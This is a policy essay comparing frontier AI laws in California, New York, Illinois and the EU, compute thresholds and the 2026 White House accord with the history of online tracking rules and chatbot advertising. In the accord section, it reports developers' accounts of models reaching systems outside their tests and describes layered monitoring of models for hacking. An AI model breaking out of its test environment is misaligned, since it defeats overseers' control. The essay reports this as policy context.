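Binding rules for frontier AI are recent and cover few companies. As of December 2026, developers of the most capable models have legal duties in the European Union and California. Laws in New York and Illinois take effect on 1 January 2027. The US federal government relies on voluntary promises, and Congress has repeatedly considered overriding the state laws but has not done so.

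Most of these rules apply only when training a model takes more than a set amount of computation, called a compute threshold. Legislators measure computation in operations, such as single additions or multiplications. A common way to estimate the total is to multiply the number of parameters (the values that training adjusts) by the number of word fragments the model trains on, and then by six. A model with 1 trillion parameters and 15 trillion word fragments would therefore need about 6 × 10¹² × 1.5 × 10¹³ = 9 × 10²⁵ operations, which is nine times the EU's main threshold of 10²⁵ and just below the American threshold of 10²⁶.

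### The promises of 2023

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Microsoft, promised the Biden administration that they would test models before release, protect them from theft and publish reports on what the models could do. Eight more, including Nvidia and IBM, joined in September, as the Verge reported in *More companies commit to the White House AI safety accord*. No agency enforced the promises, and breaking them carried no penalty. The companies said they intended to keep the promises until regulations on the same subjects came into force.

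In October 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which required developers to tell the government about models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but the threshold remained in use because state legislators had already begun to copy it.

### California's vetoed bill and its successor

SB 1047, a bill by California state senator Scott Wiener, covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and at least $100 million of computing to train. Developers would have had to guard against catastrophic harm before training began, keep the ability to shut a model down completely and hire outside auditors. Companies that rent out large computing clusters would have had to check their customers' identities. The attorney general could have sought 10% of a model's computing cost for a first violation.

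The bill let a state agency change the threshold for training operations from 2027, but not replace it with a different kind of measure. Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes critics' fear that this would make the threshold obsolete, so that it caught routine development and missed smaller models made dangerous by more efficient training. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024 for a similar reason, saying that regulating only the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security". Industry had also fought the bill, and Dean Ball was among its critics. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules by the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that even strong European supporters of AI safety would have thought the bill too burdensome.

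Wiener's next bill, SB 53, became law in September 2025 and took effect in January 2026. It applies in full to "large frontier developers", which have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and had revenue above $500 million the year before. The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires them to do four main things:

- Publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe how the company approaches ten subjects, such as judging whether a model is dangerous, reducing the danger and protecting the model from theft.
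- Publish a report with each new model that summarises its risk assessments and how far outside evaluators took part.
- Send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from models used inside the company.
- Report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone's life is in imminent danger.

The law is about catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. It forbids materially false statements about such risks and protects employees who report them.

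Only the attorney general can seek the penalty, which is at most $1 million per violation. That is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company that counts as large. An earlier version allowed $10 million, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly. Smaller developers with a model above the threshold must also report incidents and publish basic information, but the penalty section does not mention them.

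SB 53 fixes the threshold, the revenue test and the penalty in statute. Each year from January 2027, the Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions, but only the legislature can change them. The Office of Emergency Services' only independent power is to accept compliance with an equivalent federal rule on incident reports. The law has no sunset clause, but it does not apply where federal law preempts it.

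### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed a stricter bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on the understanding that legislators would amend it, and she signed the final version on 27 March 2026. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that the amendment cut the maximum penalties to a tenth of their earlier level, so a first violation now costs at most $1 million and later ones at most $3 million each. The amendment also adopted California's revenue test. Developers no longer have to publish their safety plans before releasing a model, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*.

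The final text of New York's RAISE Act copies much of SB 53 but adds a duty that resembles registration (New York State Senate). To develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state, a large developer must file a disclosure statement, renew it at least every two years, and pay a share of the regulator's costs. The regulator, a new office in the Department of Financial Services, made its first full-time hire in September (Spangler, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, 2026) and opened registration on 10 November. A week later, the attorney general announced a separate unit to enforce the law (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026).

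New York's office can also write rules. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) lists this power among the main differences from California. Hochul has said the state could require safeguards such as a "kill switch", the most disputed part of SB 1047. The office presumably cannot change the 10²⁶ figure, because the statute sets it, but from 2028 it must report on the law each year and recommend any updates.

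Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, the first state law to require a yearly audit by an independent third party (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). California and New York had considered requiring outside review but dropped it.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits from 1 January 2028 |
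| Time to report most incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 15 days |
| Outside audit | Optional | Optional | Every year |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Who can seek it | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general |

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) considers the three laws a de facto national standard because companies release the same models nationwide. Michigan and Massachusetts are discussing similar bills.

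### General-purpose models under the EU AI Act

The EU adopted its AI Act in 2024. The Act's duties for general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks, have applied since August 2025. All developers of such models must document them and have a policy for complying with copyright law. Guidelines from the European Commission treat the use of 10²³ computing operations in training as a sign that a model is general-purpose.

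The EU AI Act presumes that models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations pose "systemic risk". Their developers must also evaluate the models, assess and reduce their risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. These duties cover more models than the American laws do, and more kinds of harm, including violations of fundamental rights and large-scale manipulation.

Because the Act describes the four duties only broadly, the Commission had independent experts draft a code of practice with companies and other groups. Signing is voluntary, and Meta refused in 2025, but developers that don't sign must still show that they comply with the Act. The code requires outside evaluation unless the model is similar to one already considered safe or the developer cannot find qualified evaluators. It also sets deadlines for reporting incidents, from two days for serious disruption of critical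 infrastructure to fifteen for harm to health, rights, property or the environment.

The Commission's AI Office enforces these duties. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The EU can also revise these rules more easily than California can revise SB 53. Without amending the Act, the Commission can rewrite its guidelines on its own and have the code updated. It can change the 10²⁵ threshold through a delegated act, a decision that takes effect unless Parliament or the Council objects. The AI Office can move a model that falls below the threshold into the higher tier if the model's abilities justify it. The Act as a whole has no sunset clause, but the Commission must review it by August 2029 and every four years after that.

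### The postponed high-risk duties

The EU has already changed another part of the Act, the rules for high-risk systems. These rules cover AI used for purposes such as hiring, lending and policing, or built into products such as medical devices. A company that sells software for sorting job applications must follow them even if it rents the underlying model from OpenAI, which has separate duties under the rules for general-purpose models.

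The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, and from 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay as part of the Digital Omnibus, mainly because the technical standards that companies needed in order to comply were not ready. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the first deadline. It moved the start dates to 2 December 2027 and, for AI in regulated products, 2 August 2028, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The duties on general-purpose models stayed in force.

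This counts against the claim that early rules persist even when they are bad (Claim 2). Legislators found a practical fault in a two-year-old law and dealt with it in about eight months. The amendment that relaxed the law also tightened it by banning apps that generate fake nude images of people.

The evidence has limits. The EU adopted the AI Act early in the life of the technology, but companies already sold hiring and credit software by then, so it is not an early rule in the strict sense. Nobody had yet been required to comply with the high-risk duties when the EU moved their start date, just as nobody had been required to follow the US rule on Internet providers when Congress repealed it in 2017. Moving a date is also easier than agreeing on different duties.

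The cookie proposals were in the same Commission package as the AI proposal and are still in negotiation. The AI proposal probably moved faster partly because it had a deadline. Another reason is that delaying the AI rules spared companies a cost, whereas a binding browser signal would have imposed one on advertisers. The comparison suggests that the EU can change a law quickly when the change suits the companies it regulates. It is much less informative about how quickly the EU could strengthen a rule that turned out to be too weak.

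### The White House accord

The Trump administration came into office opposed to most AI regulation. It became more worried about safety in April 2026, when Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos, a model that could find thousands of software vulnerabilities by itself. Officials considered requiring a government review before release, but the executive order Trump signed in June set up a voluntary scheme in which companies give the government early access to their models. The government kept the details confidential, and in September a coalition of advocacy groups asked it to publish them (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026).

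On 29 September 2026 Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI. According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), the two-page text sets out four layers of control. Each company should monitor its models for dangerous abilities and for hacking, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, have an outside auditor check it too, and have an independent board committee oversee the whole arrangement. The concern about hacking followed reports by Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI that models had reached systems outside their tests.

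Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the accord had no dates until the companies agreed on some in early December. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to have held a board committee meeting on compliance. The auditors have no binding deadline for finishing their work.

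A government task force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, meets the companies to discuss progress, but the accord gives it no power to penalise them. Trump called the accord morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. The signatories can revise their standards whenever they agree to, and any of them can leave. Microsoft and Amazon, which made promises in 2023, are not among the six signatories.

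### Federal attempts to override state laws

In 2025 the House of Representatives approved a ten-year ban on state AI laws as part of a large budget bill, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. That December Trump ordered a task force to be set up to challenge state AI laws in court and proposed withholding some federal money from states with "onerous" ones. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, and New York and Illinois went ahead with their own AI laws.

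Two drafts in Congress have since proposed national safety duties in exchange for pre-empting state laws. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a House draft on 4 June 2026 that would suspend state laws on AI development for three years, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported. The draft would also require audits of the leading developers twice a year. House Democrats rejected it within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

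In September, Senate negotiators worked on a stronger version. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that it would impose a legal duty of care on developers, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. Congress had passed neither draft by early December, so the state laws remained in force.

The House draft's pre-emption of state rules would expire after three years. If federal rules proved weak, states could then act again without first persuading Congress to repeal anything. A permanent override would leave them dependent on Congress, which has still not passed a general privacy law.

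### Safety frameworks compared with privacy policies

American regulators could punish an advertising company for breaking its own privacy policy, so companies had a reason to promise little. SB 53 and the RAISE Act partly recreate that incentive. A developer faces a penalty if it fails to follow its safety framework, but it writes the framework itself, and neither statute sets a maximum acceptable level of risk.

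Suppose a developer's framework commits it to let outside experts test whether each new model could help someone make a biological weapon. The tests would take two months, and a competitor is about to release a similar model. If the developer skips the tests, California can seek a penalty of up to $1 million. But the developer can delete the commitment, as long as its framework still describes its general approach to using outside experts. It could then apparently release the model lawfully without the tests, and it would have 30 days to publish the change and a reason for it. DoubleClick did something similar in 1999, when it rewrote its promise of anonymity before announcing a database with people's names.

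The developer in this example would have less freedom than DoubleClick had. Federal law did not require DoubleClick to have a privacy policy, whereas a large AI developer has to address all ten subjects. When it released the model, the developer would also have to disclose how much outside evaluators were involved. Some duties, including those to report incidents and not to mislead people about catastrophic risk, apply whatever a company promises in its framework.

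Specialists can also compare AI frameworks in detail, since only a few companies have to publish them, whereas hardly anyone could read the privacy policies of all the sites they visited, let alone those of the advertising networks behind them. California legally protects employees who report a dangerous gap between a company's framework and its practice. Legislators removed that protection from New York's bill.

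Public scrutiny helps only if companies respond to it, and their record before these laws was mixed. CSIS cites the Future of Life Institute's 2025 index, in which only three of seven companies reported substantial testing for dangerous abilities linked to large-scale risks, although all seven knew that outsiders were grading them. Reports under SB 53 should be more complete, but California's first annual summary of safety incidents is not due until January 2027.

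Supporters of the state laws think disclosure suits the present stage of AI. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), by John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, calls it the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. The Clinton administration made much the same argument about the Internet in 1997. The argument is stronger now because the states have made disclosure compulsory, while the administration asked only for voluntary notices. But disclosure remained the main American safeguard against online tracking for decades, so starting with it does not guarantee that further rules will follow.

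The laws therefore closely resemble privacy policies in how they treat safety measures, but much less in how they treat information. The Illinois audits will narrow the gap between what a company promises and what it does, but checking compliance cannot strengthen a weak promise. The AI Act avoids this problem in principle, because its duty to reduce systemic risks does not depend on what the company has promised.

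### Whether voluntary commitments delay laws or prepare them

The state laws contain good evidence that voluntary commitments can make binding rules easier to adopt. In the findings of both SB 53 and the RAISE Act, legislators wrote that major developers had already adopted safety frameworks voluntarily, but that not all of them disclosed enough. Both laws made the practice compulsory. Anthropic had published a proposal for such a law and supported SB 53. Leading AI companies had also promised at a summit in Seoul in 2024 to publish frameworks, so a law requiring them added little burden for most of the industry.

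Voluntary practice also seems to have limited what legislators could pass. CSIS found that the strictest state proposals failed, while those that mirrored existing industry practice became law. Legislators dropped shutdown duties after SB 1047 and removed mandatory outside evaluation from the California and New York bills. Some of those provisions may have been bad ideas, so their removal does not show that voluntary commitments weakened a good law. Illinois is an exception because it required audits that were not yet standard practice.

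The evidence of delay comes mainly from US federal policy. In 2023 OpenAI publicly called for the government to license powerful models. The White House obtained promises from AI companies and then issued an executive order, which lasted fifteen months. By 2025 the government had turned against regulation. Congress rarely regulates technology, so a serious attempt to pass a statute in 2023 might have failed anyway, but the promises made the lack of a statute easier to accept.

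The accord may now have a similar effect. It launched about two weeks after reports that senators wanted a power to block unsafe models. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president used the launch to praise working with AI companies instead of regulating them. This is consistent with an attempt to prevent a law, but the timing alone does not prove it, and the recent incidents gave the companies another reason to sign. The text also allows for the measures to become law eventually. If the companies hire auditors this month, legislators will find it harder to argue that mandatory audits are impractical.

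Self-regulation can weaken in the absence of a law, as it did when the Network Advertising Initiative lost most of its members after the threat of a federal law faded. Frontier developers, however, cannot drop their frameworks in California even if federal interest in regulation fades. Voluntary commitments in AI have so far shaped the content of state laws and probably sped up their passage. They seem more likely to have delayed federal law than to have sped it up, though no bill has come close enough to passing to test that.

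### Whether compute thresholds are becoming entrenched

A compute threshold has a practical advantage over a test of what a model can do, because a developer can estimate training compute before training starts. Training compute was also a reasonable guide to ability in 2023, when developers improved models mostly by making the main training run larger. Developers have since relied more on reinforcement learning, which trains a model on the results of its own attempts at tasks, and on letting models compute for longer before they answer. They also use distillation, which trains a small model on a larger one's output.

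The state laws cover only part of this. California and New York count fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards the total, but not computation spent on answering users. If the model in the first example, with 9 × 10²⁵ operations, used another 2 × 10²⁵ in reinforcement learning, it would reach 1.1 × 10²⁶ and fall under both laws. A distilled model with 100 billion parameters, trained on 10 trillion word fragments, would need only 6 × 10²⁴ operations. However capable it was, it would fall below the American threshold and even the EU's, although the AI Office could still designate it.

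New York's legislators noticed this problem. After the Chinese company DeepSeek released a cheap and capable distilled model in January 2025, an earlier version of the RAISE Act covered distilled models that cost at least $5 million in computing. The final version does not. CSIS suggests legislators realised developers could find other ways to make small models powerful. That is a good reason not to name a particular technique, but the legislators did not replace the provision with anything else.

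Outsiders also have difficulty telling which models are covered. As of May 2026, the research group Epoch AI listed only three models above 10²⁶ operations, two from xAI and one from OpenAI, and about fifteen between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶. If the list were accurate, the state laws would not cover Anthropic or its Mythos model, which had just alarmed the White House. The list is probably wrong on this point, since developers rarely publish the figures and Epoch AI has to estimate them. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) names Anthropic among the companies that must register. Regulators still depend on developers to report whether their models exceed the threshold.

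The American threshold shows signs of becoming entrenched. It survived the repeal of the order that introduced it, and legislators kept it in SB 53 after Newsom had criticised SB 1047 for relying on model size. Under California's statute, only the legislature can change it. Change is also harder because a state that moved the threshold alone would give up the common standard that companies and several legislators wanted. SB 53 directs the Department of Technology to follow a federal definition where that suits the law's purposes, so a threshold chosen by Congress could spread to the states.

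However, the laws are very new. The threshold is not yet fully entrenched, because many of the people concerned still consider compute a useful first filter when combined with other tests. Before its law took effect, New York replaced its purely compute-based definition of a large developer with one that includes revenue. The EU can change its threshold without a new law. Companies have built far less around the 10²⁶ threshold than advertisers built around the cookie.

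The American threshold is at risk of entrenchment. It resembles the age limit and knowledge standard that Congress fixed in the US children's privacy law. As in that law, the more lasting fault may be a gap that benefits companies, because developers of capable models below the threshold have no reason to ask for a lower one. Developers whose ordinary models exceed the threshold would have a reason to ask for a higher one, though the revenue test already exempts smaller developers from most duties. California's Department of Technology must send the legislature its first recommendations on the definitions by 1 January 2027.

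## What the advertising cases share and how frontier AI differs

The table compares the main attempts to limit tracking. "Early" means that the companies that would lose from the rule had not yet formed an industry.

| Rule or setting | Timing | What it required | Who enforced it | Could an agency amend it? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cookie standard, 1997 | Drafted early, published late | Default: third-party cookies off | Nobody | No | Browser makers ignored it |
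| COPPA, 1998 | Early for social networks and apps | Default: no data from under-13s without a parent's consent | FTC | Partly | Less tracking on children's services, little protection elsewhere |
| Advertising networks' principles, 2000 | Late | Disclosure and, for most data, a right to object | FTC, for broken promises | No | Most members left |
| EU cookie rule, 2009 | Late | Consent | National regulators | No | Consent banners |
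| Do Not Track, 2010 | Late | A signal, usually off by default | Nobody | No | Companies ignored it |
| GDPR, 2016 | Late | Consent or another legal ground | National regulators | No | Tracking grew more slowly |
| Global Privacy Control in California, 2020 | Late | A binding signal, usually off by default | Attorney general and state privacy agency | Yes | Fines, but patchy compliance |
| Chrome's cookie plan, 2020 | Late | Default: third-party cookies off | Google | No, but the UK competition authority could delay it | Google dropped it |
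| Apple's tracking prompt, 2021 | Late | Default: no tracking across apps | Apple | No | Most people refused tracking |

Apple's prompt is the strongest evidence against Claim 1, that practices left unregulated become too costly to change. Chrome's cookie plan supports only a narrower claim, that a practice becomes hard to change for a company that earns money from it.

Claim 2 is that early rules persist even when they are bad. The EU cookie rule is the strongest evidence against it, because it is the most persistent rule in the table and it came late. COPPA's "actual knowledge" test does fit the claim, but one early rule and one late rule with the same problem suggest that legislatures are slow to repair laws whether they were passed early or late.

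The cookie rule is also the strongest counterexample to Claim 3, that waiting produces better-informed rules, because it did not reflect what engineers had understood about browser defaults in 1996. But California did learn from experience when it made a signal much like Do Not Track legally binding.

The cases best support Claim 4, that defaults and enforcement matter more than dates. Tracking changed most clearly on children's services under COPPA and on iPhones under Apple's prompt. These changes began 23 years apart, but both combined a protective default with someone able to enforce it. Chrome's plan is the strongest evidence against the claim. Google could have enforced its new default in software, but by 2020 its rivals depended on the old one. Google also had its own income to protect, so the date explains only part of the plan's failure.

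### How far nine cases can go

The nine rows are not independent tests, because some of the later results are consequences of earlier ones. Do Not Track's failure shaped California's rule, and the GDPR's definition of consent changed what the older cookie rule required. French regulators objected to Apple's prompt partly because it did not satisfy the GDPR.

The list also leans towards famous failures. People write at length about cookie banners and much less about practices that companies gave up without a fight. Snyder's *Advertising in AI Chatbots* mentions one such practice, which is Google's use of the content of people's Gmail messages to personalise advertisements. Google said in 2017 that it would stop. A list with more such cases would make tracking look easier to change.

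Comparing American rules with European ones is also difficult because they differ in more than timing. According to *How Privacy Policies Shape the Future of the Online Economy* (Miller, 2025), a Mercatus Center paper, American law treats privacy more as a consumer preference, while the EU treats it as a fundamental right. The FTC also enforces privacy case by case. For a first offence, it usually negotiates a 20-year compliance programme instead of imposing a fine, with fines if the company breaks it. If a European rule of 2016 worked better or worse than an American one of 1998, any of these differences could be the reason.

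The comparison people most want, with a United States in which Congress passed the law the FTC requested in 2000, isn't available either. That law would have kept the opt-out default, so it might have changed little. The agency that wrote its detailed rules might have tightened them later, as the FTC did under COPPA, or Congress might have stopped it from doing so. Miller recalls that Congress once threatened to take away the FTC's funding when it went too far.

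### What tracking is worth

How much damage the delay did depends on the benefits and harms of tracking, and economists disagree about both. Moradi, Cheyre and Acquisti (2026) reviewed the research in *Economic Rationales for Regulating Behavioral Ads* and found very different estimates of how much publishers gain from tracking.

At the high end, Johnson, Shriver and Du found that advertisements shown to people who had opted out of behavioural advertising earned publishers 52% less than similar advertisements shown to other users. Google found the same average loss when it switched off cookies for a random group of people, and the median publisher lost 64%. Laub, Miller and Skiera examined 42 million ad impressions across 100 publishers and found that prices were 24% lower without tracking, after adjusting for differences between users, advertisers and publishers. At the low end, Marotta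 used sales data from a large media company and found that cookies raised revenue by as little as 4%.

Some of this disagreement comes from what each study measured. Google counted only payments through its own platform, but a publisher that received a low offer there could have sold the space through another exchange or directly to an agency.

More importantly, none of these studies can measure what a ban on tracking would do, because researchers have observed only what happens when some readers turn off tracking and others don't. Suppose a shoe shop spends $1,000 a month on advertisements and prefers readers it can recognise. If 1% of readers turn off tracking, the shop can ignore them and spend the whole $1,000 on the other 99%, so the price of reaching the 1% collapses. If a ban ends tracking for everybody, the shop has no recognisable readers to switch to. It might spend the $1,000 on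 advertisements in running magazines instead, or decide that advertising is no longer worth the money.

Moradi and colleagues think some publishers might gain from a ban on tracking. A golf magazine used to be the obvious place to reach golfers, but tracking lets advertisers reach the magazine's readers on YouTube or TikTok instead. Without tracking, advertisers might have to come back to the magazine. They might also move their money to search engines, where people type in what they want to buy, and then publishers would lose again.

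The evidence on advertisers is just as mixed. Goldfarb and Tucker found that after European rules limited the use of data, ads in the EU were 65% less effective at changing people's stated intent to buy. The Dutch public broadcaster Ster reported no significant change in clicks or purchases after it removed cookies. Apple's prompt hurt shops that relied heavily on Meta, but their losses were mostly missed growth, and other shops could switch to a different platform.

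Targeting can also help each shop without helping shops as a group. Suppose, with invented figures, that one of two shoe shops spends $200 on targeted advertisements and wins $500 of profit from the other. If both spend $200, the gains cancel out and each ends up $200 poorer. Neither can safely stop alone, so both would fight a rule that made stopping harder for one than for the other, although a ban on both would save them money. Moradi and colleagues raise this possibility but acknowledge that hardly anyone has tested it for behavioural advertising. They do cite a field experiment by Frick, Belo and Telang in which the advertisements worked best on people who were already likely to buy. In that experiment, the platform contributed 4.35% of the profit from the advertisement and charged the shop about 8.12%.

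The main benefit for consumers is free services. Miller argues that privacy rules reduce the income that pays for these services and hurt small firms most. Yet after Apple introduced its prompt, the number of iPhone apps fell at first but later rose above its earlier level. In an online experiment, products in targeted advertisements tended to cost more and come from lower-quality sellers than products people found by searching, though the advertisements helped little-known sellers. In another experiment, people who installed an ad blocker regretted fewer purchases. Acquisti worked on both experiments and on the review.

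The companies in the middle have clearly done well. Google's parent and Meta both had operating margins of roughly 25%, against an advertising industry average of about 11%. Moradi and colleagues conclude in their review that the industry's economic case against regulation is poorly supported, and their evidence bears this out. But the same gaps in the evidence weaken the case that regulation would make people richer. Moradi and colleagues are also less critical of studies that find benefits from privacy rules than of studies that find costs. For example, they suggest that the disappearance of apps after the GDPR may not have mattered much, because many had few users and no recent updates. That is plausible for the old apps but doesn't account for the new ones that developers never made.

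Tracking is worth a lot to many individual firms, but nobody knows whether it is worth anything to the economy as a whole, so nobody can reliably estimate the economic effect of the years of delay. The evidence does not show that online tracking was an economic disaster, or that it was an economic success that regulation would have ruined. The case that governments acted too late rests mainly on privacy itself and on how hard it was for people to refuse tracking.

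### Advertising in AI assistants

Advertising is now growing in chatbots, where it is less than a year old. In 2024 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the combination of advertising and AI "uniquely unsettling", according to *OpenAI's New Business Model* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026). In January 2026, after internal documents had projected a $14 billion loss by the end of the year, the company announced it would test ads in ChatGPT.

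OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) reports that ChatGPT's advertising business reached an annual revenue rate of $1 billion less than 200 days after its launch. The number of advertisers rose from 20,000 in late August to more than 100,000 in October, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries*. The annual revenue rate rose from $2 billion before the holidays to $3 billion after the Cyber Monday sales, though EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026) says that this peak may not last. The entire US online advertising industry had revenue of about $300 million in 1996.

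Suppose the woman who looked at running shoes asks ChatGPT for a training plan for her first ten-kilometre race. One system writes the answer. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) describes a separate system that turns the conversation into search queries and numerical summaries and looks for matching advertisements. A language model then interprets the conversation and nominates candidate advertisements. The system also runs an auction, according to Osmundson's *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (2026), and a labelled advertisement for shoes appears below the training plan. OpenAI says that advertisements do not influence the answers and that advertisers do not see the conversations.

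An advertisement matched to the current chat resembles an advertisement for shoes on a sports page. It becomes behavioural advertising if the shoes reappear a week later when the user asks about a holiday. Snyder, privacy counsel at the Network Advertising Initiative, considers this second use of conversations more consequential. OpenAI treats personalisation based on past chats as a separate setting. The company said that users could turn personalised advertising off, which implies that it is on by default.

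OpenAI had promised not to show advertisements near sensitive topics such as health, but had not said whether a conversation about a personal crisis could affect the advertisements the same person saw later. Markey (2026), the senator behind COPPA, asked the company about this gap. A chatbot may hold far more sensitive personal information than an advertising network, because people confide in it and answer its questions.

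AI companies have not settled on one approach to advertising. Anthropic has promoted its assistant as free of advertisements. Meta announced in 2025 that it would use conversations with its chatbot to personalise advertisements on Facebook and Instagram.

State legislators have so far concentrated on children. On 28 October 2026 New York banned a dozen "unsafe" features in companion chatbots that talk to minors (Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*). Many of this year's laws on AI companions require the chatbot to tell minors that it is not human. *State and Federal Developments in Minors' Privacy in 2026* (Inside Privacy, 2026) does not list advertising among the laws' common elements. General privacy laws such as the GDPR still apply.

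Utah passed a more specific rule in March 2025, ten months before OpenAI's announcement. It bars mental health chatbots from advertising a product during a conversation unless they clearly identify the advertisement, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Overview of Utah's 2025 Enacted AI Legislation* (2025). The law also limits how what people type can be used to choose advertisements, and National Law Review puts the maximum fine at $2,500 per violation. The rule was early because it came before the business it restricts had taken shape. It probably does not cover general assistants such as ChatGPT.

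A wider rule would still be fairly cheap. Legislators could, for example, require opt-in consent before a company uses past conversations to choose advertisements. Even at the Cyber Monday rate, advertising would bring in less than a tenth of the about $35 billion in revenue that OpenAI projected for 2026, and the company could keep showing advertisements matched to the current conversation.

However, the opposition is better prepared than it was in 1996. Criteo, an established ad tech company, has already connected its systems to ChatGPT, and it belongs to the Network Advertising Initiative, which wrote the opt-out principles of 2000. Snyder wants the industry to act "while the norms for this medium are still being written". His proposals are sensible, but a default written by the industry can last a long time, as the one in the 2000 principles did.

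Users may also become dependent on AI assistants. The essay on Schneier on Security predicts that people will find it hard to leave an assistant that has learned their habits, because they would have to start again with another company. It suggests requiring companies to let users take this data with them. Advertising networks created no such dependence in the people they tracked, most of whom did not know the networks existed.

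### Where frontier AI differs from ad tech

Advertising in AI assistants is similar enough to online tracking that the old lessons apply fairly directly. The comparison is weaker for the frontier AI rules in California, New York, Illinois and the EU, which deal mostly with other dangers, such as help with weapons or attacks on infrastructure.

**Harm.** Online tracking does a little harm to each person. In 2022 Meta agreed to pay $725 million over Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had obtained data on Facebook users, and Moradi and colleagues point out that this came to only a few dollars per person affected. This kind of harm builds up over years, so a legislature that acts late can still prevent most of the harm to come. But an AI model that helped someone release a dangerous virus could do its worst damage before any legislature met, and regulating too late would then not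 be a corrigible mistake in Collingridge's sense.

The danger of a sudden disaster, if it is real, is the most important difference between frontier AI and online advertising, and it favours earlier rules. The advertising record cannot show how likely such a disaster is, but it suggests that small harms rarely produce enough anger to pass a law. A sudden accident probably would, as thalidomide did for drug regulation, so AI rules may not take twenty years, as tracking rules did. But if the first accident is very large, rules passed in response will come too late to prevent its harm.

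The EU cookie rule applied to millions of websites, and regulators could check only a few of them. A handful of companies develop frontier models, so a regulator can read every safety framework and question every developer. This makes an early rule cheaper, because small firms do not have to comply with it. It also makes a late rule easier to enforce, so the small number of companies does not by itself determine when to regulate.

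On balance, the small number of frontier AI companies favours acting early, for two reasons. Concentration gives each company more influence over the rules, as Google's position in both browsers and advertising showed. The number may also grow, since distillation already makes capable models cheaper to build, and a rule designed for five companies would work much less well for five hundred.

**The pace of change.** Third-party cookies worked in much the same way in 2020 as in 1996, so a good rule on browser defaults could have lasted for decades. AI training methods have changed so fast since 2023 that compute thresholds are already becoming outdated. This is a reason to delay rules that name a technique or a number, or at least to let an agency change the number. Duties to report accidents or protect employees who raise concerns depend much less on training methods, so fast change is a weak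 reason to postpone them. Fast change also shortens the time between a warning and the harm, which is a reason to have those duties in place beforehand.

There is some reason to doubt the argument that a technology is changing too fast to regulate. The White House used it in 1997 to explain why it would not regulate the Internet, but the cookie then stayed the same for a generation. The contrast between stable advertising technology and fast-changing AI is also less clear than it looks, because phones gave companies new ways to recognise people and the FTC had to update COPPA's list of protected data to keep up.

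Many publishers depend on advertising, and Meta gets almost all its revenue from it. OpenAI calls advertising one pillar of its business, alongside subscriptions, sales to companies and fees from developers who build on its models. A company with several sources of income can give one up more easily, so waiting to regulate advertising in AI assistants is less risky than waiting to regulate tracking was.

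Safety rules are different, because subscribers, businesses, developers and advertisers all pay more for a service built on a better model. A rule that slowed the release of more capable models would therefore threaten all four sources of income, giving AI companies about as much reason to fight it as advertising networks had to fight the cookie standard. That reason will grow with their income, which favours regulating earlier.

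**International rivalry.** If Europe restricts tracking and the United States does not, European advertising companies may lose business, but no government's security is threatened. In AI, governments fear that falling behind would make them less secure. A country that slows its own developers may let a rival with weaker safeguards take the lead, and it would then have held back its industry without becoming safer. This is the best reason to delay rules that slow developers and that only one country would adopt, or to negotiate them with other countries first.

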